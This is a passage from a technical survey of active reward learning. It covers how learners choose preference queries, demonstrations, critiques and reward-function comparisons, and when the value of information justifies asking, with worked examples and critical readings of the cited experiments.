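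The grouping step leaves fewer questions per round, so the learner can keep asking until later in training. To check whether this explained the gain, Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over a similar period on one task. Those methods improved but still did worse. In a small test with a real person, a four-legged robot learned to stand and wave a hind leg from 150 comparisons and succeeded in all 10 final trials, whereas the robot trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The person already knew the task, and one participant is too few to say much about people in general.

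Feng and colleagues call Information Directed Reward Learning promising but computationally demanding, and they didn't include it in their experiments. Unlike both recent-behaviour methods, it can ask about behaviour that might be best even if the current policy behaves quite differently, provided a candidate policy has learned that behaviour.

### How much uncertainty off the best path matters

In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) worked out where errors in the reward model do harm when the learner has only a fixed set of recordings. Their pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of error from every estimated reward, so it almost never overrates anything.

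In the earlier example, 100 behaviours have true returns from 0 to 99. Suppose a pessimistic model scores the best one at 90 and overrates none of the others. The policy picks the behaviour with the highest score, which must be at least 90, and that behaviour has a true return at least as high as its score. The regret is therefore at most 9, however much the model underrates the other 99.

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of this form:

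regret ≤ (error from the fixed recordings) + (2α / (1 − γ)) · √(average σ²)

Here σ is the reward model's uncertainty, α sets the width of the safety margin, and the average covers only the states and actions of the best policy. More answers can reduce σ but can't improve the recordings. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features and that the learner uses pessimistic estimates. If the learner trains its policy on ordinary estimates instead, it can choose an overrated behaviour that the best policy never uses, so it still needs to ask about its current behaviour.

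The learner doesn't know the best policy in advance, so Zhang and colleagues use a substitute score, which multiplies a measure of uncertainty by a measure of how readily a state leads to others that currently look valuable. The earlier *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) also chose reward labels by their effect on the policy, but its learner didn't use them to train a reward model.

They tested the score by asking for numerical rewards for single recorded steps. They measured what share of states needed labels before the policy reached 95% of the return it would have had with every reward known. In a large maze, their method needed labels for 0.15% of the states, compared with 2.79% for uncertainty alone and 2.88% for random choice. On HalfCheetah it needed 0.71%, compared with 4.10% for a method that considered only where a state leads. Either part of the score can fail badly on its own, because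 uncertain states may be irrelevant and the states that look valuable may be the wrong ones.

The same experiments included a version of Information Directed Reward Learning adapted to fixed recordings. It did well in the large maze, needing 0.64% of the labels. On HalfCheetah it needed 6.18%, not much less than the 7.06% for random choice, and to reach 80% of the full return it needed 2.20%, far more than the 0.36% for random choice. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates of the policies' returns in a more complex task. They were testing a competitor to their own method in a setting it wasn't designed for, but Lindner and colleagues had also found that it did worse than random questions on HalfCheetah.

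### Using the reward in a new environment

Asking so few questions is a disadvantage if the environment changes. The food-gathering robot never asked about the pear, so if somebody removes a wall and the pear comes within reach, the robot can't determine whether to fetch it, while a learner that had asked for all four ratings could.

Lindner and colleagues accept this objection. They write that their method may not be the best choice for learning a reward model that generalises well, because they designed it to find a good policy in one environment. They suggest a future version could look for a reward model that leads to good policies across a distribution of environments. They present the method as an addition to existing ones.

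In the food example, that change would require the robot to ask some of the questions the method had let it skip. Suppose the robot must choose between the apple and the corn in one maze, and between the cherry and the pear in another. Each of the four ratings then removes the same amount of uncertainty about a choice the robot will face. As the range of environments widens, the learner comes closer to needing the whole reward function.

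Wilde and colleagues studied how well success in one situation predicts success in another. They generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated people and tested the estimates in five driving scenes that differed in where the other car started. The cost of an estimate's path in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with its cost in the training scene, but only 0.28 with the distance between the estimated and true weights. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

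But for the mobile robot, neither measure predicted anything. Its features record which areas of the building it enters, so a good route between two rooms reveals little about the rest of the building. In the driving task, estimates with almost exactly the right weights gave the best path in every new scene, so learning the whole reward function does transfer if the learner can ask enough questions. The study also used random estimates of the weights, so it doesn't show that rewards learned with maximum regret transfer better than others.

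Designers who know where they will use the reward can choose questions with that use in mind. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let them choose a measure of how closely two reward functions agree, such as how similarly they rank a set of trajectories from the new environment. The learner then asks the question whose answer should most increase agreement, by this measure, among the reward functions that still fit the answers.

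Take three equally likely reward functions A, B and C, where A and B lead to the same best policy in the new environment and C leads to a different one. One question would separate A from the other two, and another would separate C. If the person makes no mistakes, both have an information gain of 0.92 bits. Now measure agreement as the chance that two reward functions drawn at random from those that remain lead to the same best policy:

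after separating A: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 67%

after separating C: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 100%

The question about C ranks first under the new score, because its answer leaves nothing relevant unknown. Ellis and colleagues also showed that ordinary information gain is a special case of their score. To compute their score, the learner draws one sample of reward functions and reweights the pairs for each possible answer, so it doesn't need to train any policies.

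They tested the method in three simulations where the learner asked questions in one setting and the learned reward was meant for another. In the first, most of the features had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, the learner asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient, and the reward was for a different model. In the third, it asked about comments in a Reddit forum on veterinary advice and had to judge comments in a philosophy forum. The method beat ordinary information gain in all three.

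These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because it used examples from the new setting and ordinary information gain didn't. Ellis and colleagues measured only how well the learned reward agreed with the true one. They didn't train policies on the learned rewards, so the method's effect on behaviour in a new environment remains untested. They also didn't compare the method with random questions.

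## Producing the candidates to ask about

An acquisition function can only choose among the candidates that the learner has prepared, and every source of candidates leaves something out:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | What the robot does now, including any way it has found to exploit the reward model | Behaviour it has never tried or no longer produces |
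| The replay buffer | Everything the robot has done so far | Most behaviour that is better than the current policy's |
| Exploration | New behaviour in the real environment | Behaviour that is too dangerous or too slow to try |
| Existing recordings | What people or other policies did, at no extra risk | Actions that nobody recorded |
| A model of the environment | Any trajectory the model can represent, including accidents | Whatever the model gets wrong |

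Clips of the current policy take the least extra work to produce, because the robot has to generate them for training anyway. But if it starts every run at the left end of the table and stays there, the person never gets to judge a plate falling off the right end. The reward model's estimate of how bad that is must then be extrapolated from other clips, and the estimate matters as soon as the robot starts somewhere else. The replay buffer adds older clips, such as those of the robot breaking plates in its first hours. However, Hu and colleagues found that asking about behaviour the policy no longer produces often wastes the person's answers.

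### Exploring with a bonus for uncertainty

To get new clips, the robot has to do something new. Liang and colleagues' bonus for reward uncertainty encourages this, but the policy has to reach an uncertain state before it can learn that the bonus is there. Nabail and colleagues look for these states in advance. Their method, UBP2, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, and before each step it imagines many short plans. The score of a plan with H steps is

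score = sum over the steps of γᵗ·(r + w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂) + γᴴ·(V + w₃·u₃)

where r is the predicted reward of a step and V is the predicted return after the plan ends. The three bonuses u₁, u₂ and u₃ measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state and V. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ adjust automatically during training.

Suppose the robot can sweep the crumbs by hand, with a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, or wipe them with a cloth, with a predicted reward of 4 and an uncertainty of 2. If w₁ is 1 and the other bonuses are equal, the scores are 5.2 and 6, so the robot tries the cloth. It takes only the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The resulting clips go into the replay buffer. UBP2 ranks pairs from the whole buffer, favouring those whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain, which probably keeps most outdated clips out of the questions. After the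 last answer, the robot stops planning and an ordinary learned policy chooses its actions.

On the ten robot-arm tasks mentioned earlier, with a program as the oracle, Nabail and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The success rates are averages over the whole of training, so they reward learning early:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
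| Without the bonus for uncertain values of V | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertain next states | 69.8% |
| With all three bonuses, but without the rule for choosing comparisons | 69.3% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 60.8% |

The exploration bonus for uncertainty about the reward helped surprisingly little. Removing it lowered performance by 0.6 points, while removing the bonus for uncertain next states lowered performance by 6.3. One possible reason is that the rule for choosing comparisons already uses reward uncertainty. Another is that a robot that has learned how its environment works finds useful behaviour sooner, whatever the person wants.

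With as few as five runs per task, results on single tasks varied a lot. For example, removing the bonus for V cut success at sweeping an object into a hole from 36% to 4%, although it made little difference on average. Nabail and colleagues also tuned plan length separately for each task, an adjustment the competing methods don't have.

The bonus for uncertain next states measures total uncertainty, including the aleatoric part, so a robot could keep returning to something that is simply random, such as how crumbs scatter. The robot also has to carry out its plans to get the clips, so on a real table it would have to break plates to learn what happens when they break.

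### Asking about recordings

Recordings avoid that risk because they show only what has already happened. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had the learner draw random pairs of clips from a fixed dataset, ask about the most promising ones, and use the resulting reward model to score every recorded step. They then trained a policy on the scored recordings without any interaction with the environment.

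Such a policy can go beyond any single recording. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated point moving between random places in an open maze, and none contained a full lap. One of the researchers compared short clips, preferring anticlockwise movement. The policy learned to circle the maze by joining pieces of different recordings. In another test, the recordings came from a cart with a pole attached, moving at random. On average, the pole was upright and in view for 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 under the learned policy. Joining pieces only works if the recordings contain every part of the desired behavior.

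Recorded data also make it easy to overrate a method for choosing questions. When Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in many standard datasets with a constant, the policies did about as well. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the average return was 1,193 with the constant and 1,152 with the true reward. Many algorithms for recorded data keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so if those actions were good, the policy does well by copying them. A high score on such a dataset is therefore not evidence that the learned reward is accurate.

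Shin and colleagues picked out five datasets on which a constant reward did clearly worse. They compared random questions with questions chosen by ensemble disagreement, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100:

| Dataset | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 |
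| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 |

In their own figures, questions chosen by disagreement did worse than random questions on merging traffic, although they write that disagreement won on all five. The reward model trained on the chosen questions predicted preferences better on that task, at 88% against 84%, but produced the worse policy.

The wins are also less certain than they look because each figure averages only three runs. With a mean that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, the lead shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 in the medium maze and from 17.6 to 2.3 on HalfCheetah. When Shin and colleagues trained the policies with a different algorithm, random questions scored higher in both mazes, 87.0 to 54.8 in the small one and 41.1 to 33.1 in the medium one.

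An ensemble needs some answers before its disagreement means anything, so the learner starts with random questions. On the HalfCheetah recordings, Shin and colleagues varied the number of these initial questions and then added ten more per round. The returns were:

| Initial questions | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later questions random | 25.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Later questions by ensemble disagreement | 26.4 | 41.6 | 36.9 |

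They suggest that 25 answers are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without any selection. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A random policy's return on this task is −286, so even the largest gap, 7.4, is only about 2 points on the scale from 0 to 100. That gap also comes from three runs. Their explanation also doesn't account for disagreement doing worse with 100 initial answers than with 50.

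The number of candidates may also matter. In a small study, six people each answered 100 random comparisons about the medium maze, and the learner could use only 15 of them. Policies trained on 15 random answers had an average return of 119.8, slightly higher than the 117.3 for policies trained on answers picked by disagreement. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool, since 100 random pairs may include few that are much more informative than the rest. But pooling all 600 answers only made the two methods about equal, with returns of 122.5 and 122.6.

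Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, instead look for questions that bear on the choice of policy. For each reward model in an ensemble, their learner trains a value function on the recordings, which estimates the return a policy can expect. It then looks for the pair of trajectories A and B with the highest

score = |(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. If V₁ gives the trajectories 10 and 6 and V₂ gives them 7 and 9, the score is 6. If V₂ is simply 3 points lower for both, the score is 0, because the two functions agree on how much better A is. Yang and colleagues report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. Their method also discounts future rewards more heavily where the value functions disagree, to keep the policy from relying on overestimates, so better questions may not explain the whole gain.

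### Synthesising trajectories

A learner with a model of the environment can ask about things that have never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that designs its own trajectories:

1. The agent acts at random, and the learner trains a generative model on the results. The model estimates which starting states are likely and which state follows each action.
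2. The learner searches for a trajectory that serves one of four aims.
3. The person labels each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral, and each label stands for a fixed reward.
4. The learner retrains an ensemble of four reward models on all the labels and goes back to step 2.

The agent pursues the learned reward only when this loop has ended. The search in step 2 is called trajectory optimisation. It treats the states and actions of a trajectory as adjustable numbers and changes them little by little to increase

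J(trajectory) + λ·log p(trajectory)

Here J measures how well the trajectory serves the chosen aim, p is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. If the states are images, the search adjusts a short numerical code for each image instead of its pixels.

The four aims produce quite different questions. In a car-racing game, they led to these clips:

- For high uncertainty, where the reward models disagree, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down.
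- For high predicted reward, it drove along the road and took a bend.
- For low predicted reward, it left the road as quickly as possible.
- For novelty, meaning distance from everything the person had already labelled, it stood still, because it was moving in most of the earlier data.

The second aim, finding trajectories with high predicted reward, is useful because training a policy on the reward model pushes it towards the same kind of behaviour. The search can therefore find, in imagined trajectories, what the policy might later do for real. In the earlier example with one overrated behaviour among 100, random comparisons seldom included that behaviour, but a search for the highest predicted reward finds it first. The person labels it as bad, the learner corrects the reward model, and the next search finds either the next most overrated behaviour or a good one. The search won't find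 underrated behaviour, but underrating usually does less harm than overrating.

Reddy and colleagues saw this happen in a navigation task. A simulated agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left corner, and a few demonstrations led up and to the right to the goal. The first reward model assigned higher rewards further in that direction, so its highest-scoring trajectories went past the goal and ended in the upper right corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral. After a few more questions, the highest-scoring trajectories ended inside the goal.

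The researchers then moved the agent's start to the upper right corner, so that the trap lay close to its path. They compared ReQueST with two learners whose queries were limited to real trajectories from the original start, produced either by a policy that maximised the current reward model or by random actions. Those trajectories rarely came near the trap. Neither learner classified any unsafe states correctly, and their agents failed in 75% of runs. ReQueST's reward model classified all of them correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

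Reddy and colleagues built this task to check the idea, so the size of the gap isn't typical. When the start stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other two learners, and sometimes worse. Similarly, in a test on handwritten digits, it had a clear advantage only if the digits to be recognised were missing from the other learners' data, and its own generative model had been trained on all ten digits.

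In the car-racing game, ReQueST did better than the other learners even though the starting conditions didn't change. The others' clips were too similar to each other and seldom showed the car off the road.

Some of the benefit comes from having a generative model at all. Reddy and colleagues also drew trajectories from the model at random, without any of the four aims. This worked much worse than ReQueST in car racing, but on the digits and in navigation the aims mainly made learning faster. They then removed one aim at a time. In car racing, removing the low-reward questions hurt performance most, because the learner saw too few unsafe states. In navigation, only removing the high-uncertainty questions hurt it. High-reward questions can expose reward hacking, but in navigation the other three kinds were enough.

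### The cost of unrealistic clips

With λ = 0, the search can produce behavior that is impossible in the environment. In the navigation task, each question showed a single jump from the start to any point in the square, although a real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side. This did no harm because the simulated user's answers depended only on where the agent landed. But a person shown an impossible movement, such as a plate jumping from the table to the sink, might not know what to judge.

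The problem was clearer in car racing, where the search produced incomprehensible clips even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real recorded image and let the generative model predict every later image from the chosen actions. This strict version worked best in car racing, while the digits needed an intermediate λ and navigation needed λ = 0. Unrealistic questions seem to help when the agent will later face situations that its training environment rarely produces, but otherwise they mostly make the person's job harder.

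A realistic clip can also contain an error that nobody notices. If the generative model hasn't learned that a wet plate slips, it will show the robot carrying one safely, and the person will approve. Reddy and colleagues say the main practical limitation of their method is that good generative models are hard to train for complex visual environments. The method also isn't entirely safe, because the random actions in step 1 can cause real accidents. However, the learner could train the model on safe demonstrations instead, and one model can serve many tasks. The experiments used programs in place of human users, so they don't measure how well people judge generated clips.

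### Choosing where to request a demonstration

If the person can demonstrate the task, a candidate can be a single state, and the question is what to do there. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the states. The usual Bayesian version assumes that a person with reward function R picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

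exp(α·Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the return the person can expect under R after taking that action, and α says how reliably the person picks the best one. Each plausible reward function then predicts what the person would do in each state. If all of them predict that the robot should sweep up a crumb, a demonstration there is of little use. If half predict that it should lift a plate near the edge and half that it should push the plate back, the learner asks about the plate. The score is the entropy of the predicted action.

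This score can favour states where the person's choice is merely unpredictable, as with the learner that already knew the best action but not its exact reward. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* focuses on possible mistakes in the learner's own policy. If the policy's action in a state could be right but could also be clearly worse than another action, a demonstration there is guaranteed to provide at least a certain amount of information, in expectation, about which is true.

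People may also find it odd to name the best action for a robot arm stopped halfway across a table. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner therefore chooses only the starting state, and the person gives a complete demonstration from there. The learner calculates the expected information gain from each possible start. In a grid containing mud, water and lava with unknown rewards, the best start was in a corner from which a demonstration would reveal the most about those rewards.

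### Critiques of a single trajectory

Instead of demonstrating, the person can mark the good and bad parts of what the robot proposes. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum have the learner show one trajectory, which the person cuts into pieces and labels. A cut is quick to make, and every action in a piece gets that piece's label. In their grid tasks, an eight-step trajectory needed about two cuts on average and gave the learner eight labels. Comparing two such trajectories would give one bit, and the comparison might be hard to make if each had a good half and a bad half.

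Finding the best trajectory to show is difficult because, with four possible actions per step, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of eight actions. Building the trajectory one informative action at a time is faster, but the result may go back and forth between two cells, and people struggle to judge movement without a purpose. Cui and Niekum instead sample reward functions from the posterior, compute the best policy for each, and show the policy trajectory expected to be most informative. Every candidate is therefore a sensible attempt at some task, though possibly the wrong one.

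Cui and Niekum compared this method with random trajectories and with Lopes and colleagues' method in 100 random grids, using a program as the expert. In each round, the learner got either a critique of one eight-step trajectory or demonstrations in eight separate states. Critiques clearly beat random trajectories and slowly caught up with the demonstrations. For the same expert effort, they did better than both. That result depends on counting one cut as much work as one demonstrated action, and Cui and Niekum hadn't yet tested the method with people. The method also takes a lot of computing, because estimating the information in a single action requires two runs of MCMC, each solving the whole task thousands of times.

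### Choosing between reward functions

A designer who writes a reward function usually tries one, watches what the agent does and corrects the function. This guarantees good behaviour only in the situations the designer has watched. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants a program to buy her flights. She adjusts the penalties for price and stopovers until the program picks the right flight from a list. It never wrongly picks an overnight flight while she is adjusting it, so she forgets to penalise those, and the next time it buys one.

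An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the designer's reward function only as evidence about which behaviour is best in the training environment. This leaves the program rightly unsure about overnight flights, but gives it no way to find out what Alice thinks of them. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask her to choose between two whole reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but when she chooses the second function, the program learns that she dislikes flying at night. An error-free designer who picks the best of four reward functions gives one of four possible answers, but if she compares them in pairs, she can reveal their complete order, which has 24 possibilities.

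The learner starts with one reward function and adds whichever others give the question the most information gain. It works out the behaviour for a pool of 100 reward functions in advance, so it needs no further planning while Alice answers. If two functions differ in many ways, she may find it hard to say which is better. In a second kind of question, the learner fixes most of the weights and Alice sets one or a few of the others, perhaps with a slider, while watching the behaviour change.

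Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds with simulated designers, on choosing flights and on moving around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. Selected questions did much better than random ones, and the advantage grew with more questions, probably because a random question seldom addresses the little uncertainty that remains. Even small random questions beat ordinary inverse reward design after about five answers, so part of the gain came from asking about second-best behaviour at all. Questions that used simple weighted sums of features could still reveal a true reward that depended on combinations of those features.

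The learner can't find the weight of a feature that never occurs in the training environment, because changing that weight in a candidate reward function doesn't change how the agent behaves there. Mindermann and colleagues suggested actively designing the environments as well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a related idea for demonstrations. Its learner chooses among versions of the environment in which actions have different effects, such as a dry table and a slippery one. It requests demonstrations in each version in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then requests each further demonstration in the version it expects to be most informative. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The proven bound on its error is roughly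 inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, however many versions there are. In versions outside that set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner receives.

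## When to ask, whom to ask and how many answers suffice

An acquisition function finds the best available question, but even that question may not be worth the person's time. To decide whether to ask it, the learner has to weigh the time an answer would take against how much it expects the answer to improve the policy. This expected improvement is called the value of information.

Suppose sweeping by hand earns 5 points per table, and the robot believes that wiping with a cloth earns 2 or 7 with equal probability. Without an answer it sweeps by hand, because 5 is more than the cloth's average of 4.5. If the person tells the robot what the cloth earns, it can pick the better method in each case:

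value of the answer = (½ × 5 + ½ × 7) − 5 = 1 point per table

With 20 tables left to clean, the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 20 points, but with one table left, it should ask only if the penalty is less than 1. If the cloth earned either 2 or 4 points, the answer would be worth nothing, because the robot would sweep by hand either way.

### Paying to see each reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that can query the reward for its current action at a fixed cost c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward minus its query costs, and rewards it doesn't see still count. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that an agent should never query if c is large compared with the reward it can earn, and should always query if c is tiny; the difficult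 cases are those in between.

The simplest version, known as a multi-armed bandit, has one state and a fixed list of actions. The best strategy is to pay for an answer in every round up to some point and then stop for good. A round without asking leaves the agent with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so the value of asking can only fall.

An agent that decides when to stop by comparing the value of one more answer with c often stops too early. Suppose sweeping by hand cleans 60% of tables. The cloth cleans either 80% or 20%, and the robot gives the better case a probability of 20%. One success with the cloth raises this probability to 50% and the cloth's expected success rate to 50%, which is still below 60%. No single answer can change what the robot does, so a robot that looks one question ahead values the answer at zero.

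A second success would raise the probability to 80% and the expected rate to 68%, and the robot would switch to the cloth. The chance of two successes is 16%. If 1,000 tables remain, trying the cloth twice gains about 13 clean tables on average (0.16 × 0.08 × 1,000). If each answer counts as the loss of one clean table, the two trials lose the equivalent of less than three tables, including those the cloth leaves dirty.

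Paying for rewards also makes the problem harder in the long run. Telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by g takes roughly 1/g² observations. An ordinary learner loses only g each time it tries the worse action, while the paying agent loses c for each observation, however similar the actions are. Never finding out which is better costs up to n·g over n rounds. The worst gap is roughly the one at which learning costs as much as not learning:

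ordinary learner: 1/g = n·g, so the loss is about n^(1/2)

paying agent: c/g² = n·g, so the loss is about c^(1/3)·n^(2/3)

Over a million rounds with c = 1, the worst-case loss is around 1,000 for the ordinary learner and 10,000 for the paying agent.

An exact solution would consider every possible sequence of future answers. For the problem with six actions and 10,000 rounds that Krueger and colleagues tested, that means on the order of 10⁴⁸ situations. They proposed a shortcut instead, in which the agent keeps paying as long as

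c·m < α·L

Here m estimates how many answers in a row it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best, L is the expected loss from committing to the current favourite now, and α is a tuning constant. Including m makes the rule count the full query cost of changing the agent's choice, which may take several answers. In their bandit experiments, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given query cost, but it held up better when that cost changed. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues later found that it also did better on short bandit problems than Schulze and Evans's method, which simulates many possible futures and needs far more computation.

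When there are many states, the agent can also skip asking about those it can't avoid. Krueger and colleagues used a corridor that forks at the end. Every policy walks the whole corridor, so only the rewards of the two final states affect which policy is best. Their rule set the number of questions about each state in proportion to the estimated value of knowing its reward, which worked well in the fork. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same rule asked too often and did worse than asking equally often about every state. Never asking did remarkably well there when the cost per question was high. The agent in these experiments already knew how its environment worked. It could ask only about its current action and got the answer immediately, so a person would have to be available whenever it asked.

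### A threshold for asking

The value of information is hard to calculate for a large model, and many methods use a simpler test: ask only if the answer is still uncertain enough. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* works in rounds. In each round it receives a context, such as a prompt for a language model or a particular messy table, and picks two responses to it. It then decides whether to request a comparison. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the features of the two responses, the test is

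z = φ(A) − φ(B)

Σ = λ·I + the sum of z·zᵀ over all past queries

ask if √(zᵀ·Σ⁻¹·z) > Γ

The square root is the length of the feature difference in a norm defined by past queries. It is small when the difference points in a direction those queries have covered well and large otherwise.

Take two features, speed and noise, with λ = 1. If the person has already compared 100 pairs that differed by 1 in speed and not at all in noise, Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 101 and 1. A new pair that differs only by 1 in speed scores 1/√101, or about 0.1, and a pair that differs only by 1 in noise scores 1. With a threshold of Γ = 0.5, the learner asks about noise but not speed. Each answer about noise adds 1 to the second entry, so the score falls from 1 to 0.71, 0.58 and then 0.5, and the learner stops asking about noise after three answers. With Γ = 0.1, it would stop after 99.

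Each direction therefore takes about 1/Γ² answers, and d features take about d/Γ². To guarantee good choices, the proof sets Γ to roughly Δ/√d, which gives a bound on the number of queries of order

d² / Δ²

where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response and any worse one, in any context. With 10 features and a gap of 0.1, this is 10,000 before constants and logarithms. The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the learner eventually handles almost every new context without help. Its total regret also stays bounded, at order d²/Δ.

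This score, like the error bars in RewardUQ, gives obvious comparisons as much weight as close ones. The learner also needs the value of Δ in advance, or it has to try several values. The language-model version of the algorithm replaces the score with the gap between the two predicted rewards. The proof doesn't cover this version, as the paper acknowledges.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

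Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, completely separate environment steps from human answers. In the first phase, the robot explores without a reward, guided by a bonus for states and actions it has seldom tried. In the second, it lists a few of the recorded state-action pairs, each time adding the pair on which the remaining candidate reward functions differ most. As in Zhan and colleagues' method, the person answers only when the list is complete, here by saying whether each action was good or bad. The robot then plans a policy from its recordings and the learned reward.

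For runs of H steps, the number of answers is at most of order

H·D² / m²

Here D measures the complexity of the class of models the learner considers for the person's answers. For a linear model, D is roughly the number of features. The margin m is the probability of a correct answer minus one half. A person who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3, and one who is right 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05. By the bound, the second person would need to answer 36 times as many questions.

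The accuracy ε of the final policy doesn't appear in this bound, but the number of exploratory runs grows as 1/ε². To get twice as close to the best return, the robot needs about four times as many runs but no more answers. In the bound of Zhan and colleagues, the number of answers also grows as 1/ε². The bounds differ because Kong and Yang assume that every action is either good or bad, so enough answers determine each label exactly and leave no reward error. Zhan and colleagues estimate weights that can take any value, so a more precise estimate always takes more answers.

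Separating the phases also lets the robot reuse its exploration. If the person wants the plates stacked instead of cleared, the robot can ask new questions about the recordings it already has.

In a small simulation with a linear reward, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 answers to come within 0.02 of the best return, compared with about 200 for a learner that didn't choose its questions. Coming within 0.01 took about 150 answers and 2,000 environment steps.

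### Contexts that random questions miss

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, constructed a problem in which drawing contexts at random, instead of choosing which to ask about, leaves a gap that doesn't shrink. The problem has N contexts with the same two actions in each, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. The feature difference between the actions is (1, 0) in N − 1 of the contexts and (−0.5, 0.87) in the other.

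With N = 10,000, the construction sets the true weights to 9.2 and 16, so that the same action is better by 9.2 points in every context. If the learner asks about 100 random contexts, there is at least a 98% chance that it never draws the odd one and the person never makes a mistake. In that case, the weights that best fit the answers, among those no larger overall than the true ones, are 18.4 and 0. They predict the right action in 9,999 contexts, but in the odd one they rate the wrong action 9.2 points higher.

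Das and colleagues' own method picks the context and pair of actions with the most uncertain reward difference, measuring uncertainty with a norm much like the one in the threshold rule. The odd context differs in a direction that no other context covers, so this method would ask about it by the second question. In general, they prove that the method's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T questions.

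The gap in these results is the loss in the worst context. Averaged over all 10,000 contexts, the random learner's loss is only about 0.0009 points, and a user who meets contexts at random would rarely notice it. The average is the wrong measure if a mistake in the odd context would be serious, as it could be if that context is the one table with a lit candle on it. The construction also requires far fewer questions than contexts, because otherwise the learner could ask about every context.

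### When optimism compares the wrong things

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore optimistically, treating an uncertain action as if it were as good as the data allow. This works when trying the action reveals its reward, but a comparison reveals only how two actions differ in reward. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) proved that three recent ways of choosing comparisons for language models can fail for this reason.

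Their first example has three actions. Suppose sweeping by hand is worth 1, and wiping with a cloth and using a brush are each worth 0. An optimistic learner that hasn't tried sweeping thinks the cloth and the brush might each be much better than sweeping, so its policy favours both. If it draws both sides of every comparison from this policy, as the algorithm VPO does, it repeatedly compares the cloth with the brush. It can't learn from these answers how either one compares with sweeping, so it remains just as optimistic.

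The policy in this setting is also penalized, with strength β, for moving away from a reference policy. With probability at least 16%, the loss stays at half a point or more for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the highest possible reward. If r is 1 and β is 0.05, that is about 240 million comparisons.

Drawing one side of each comparison from the fixed reference policy, as XPO and SELM in effect do, avoids this problem but can cause another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always knocks over a glass. Good and mediocre methods both win almost every comparison with it, so the answers don't show which methods are better. Li and Yan showed that if the reference policy is bad enough, this can also last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the highest reward.

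They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measuring optimism relative to the latest policy too. The opponent then improves along with the learner. Their bound on the total regret after T rounds grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

which is close to √T for a small β and T^(2/3) for β = 1. The earlier algorithms have √T bounds, but with factors that grow exponentially with r/β. Li and Yan suspect that the slower rate is the price of removing those factors, though they haven't proved it.

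### Asking only where the winner is unsettled

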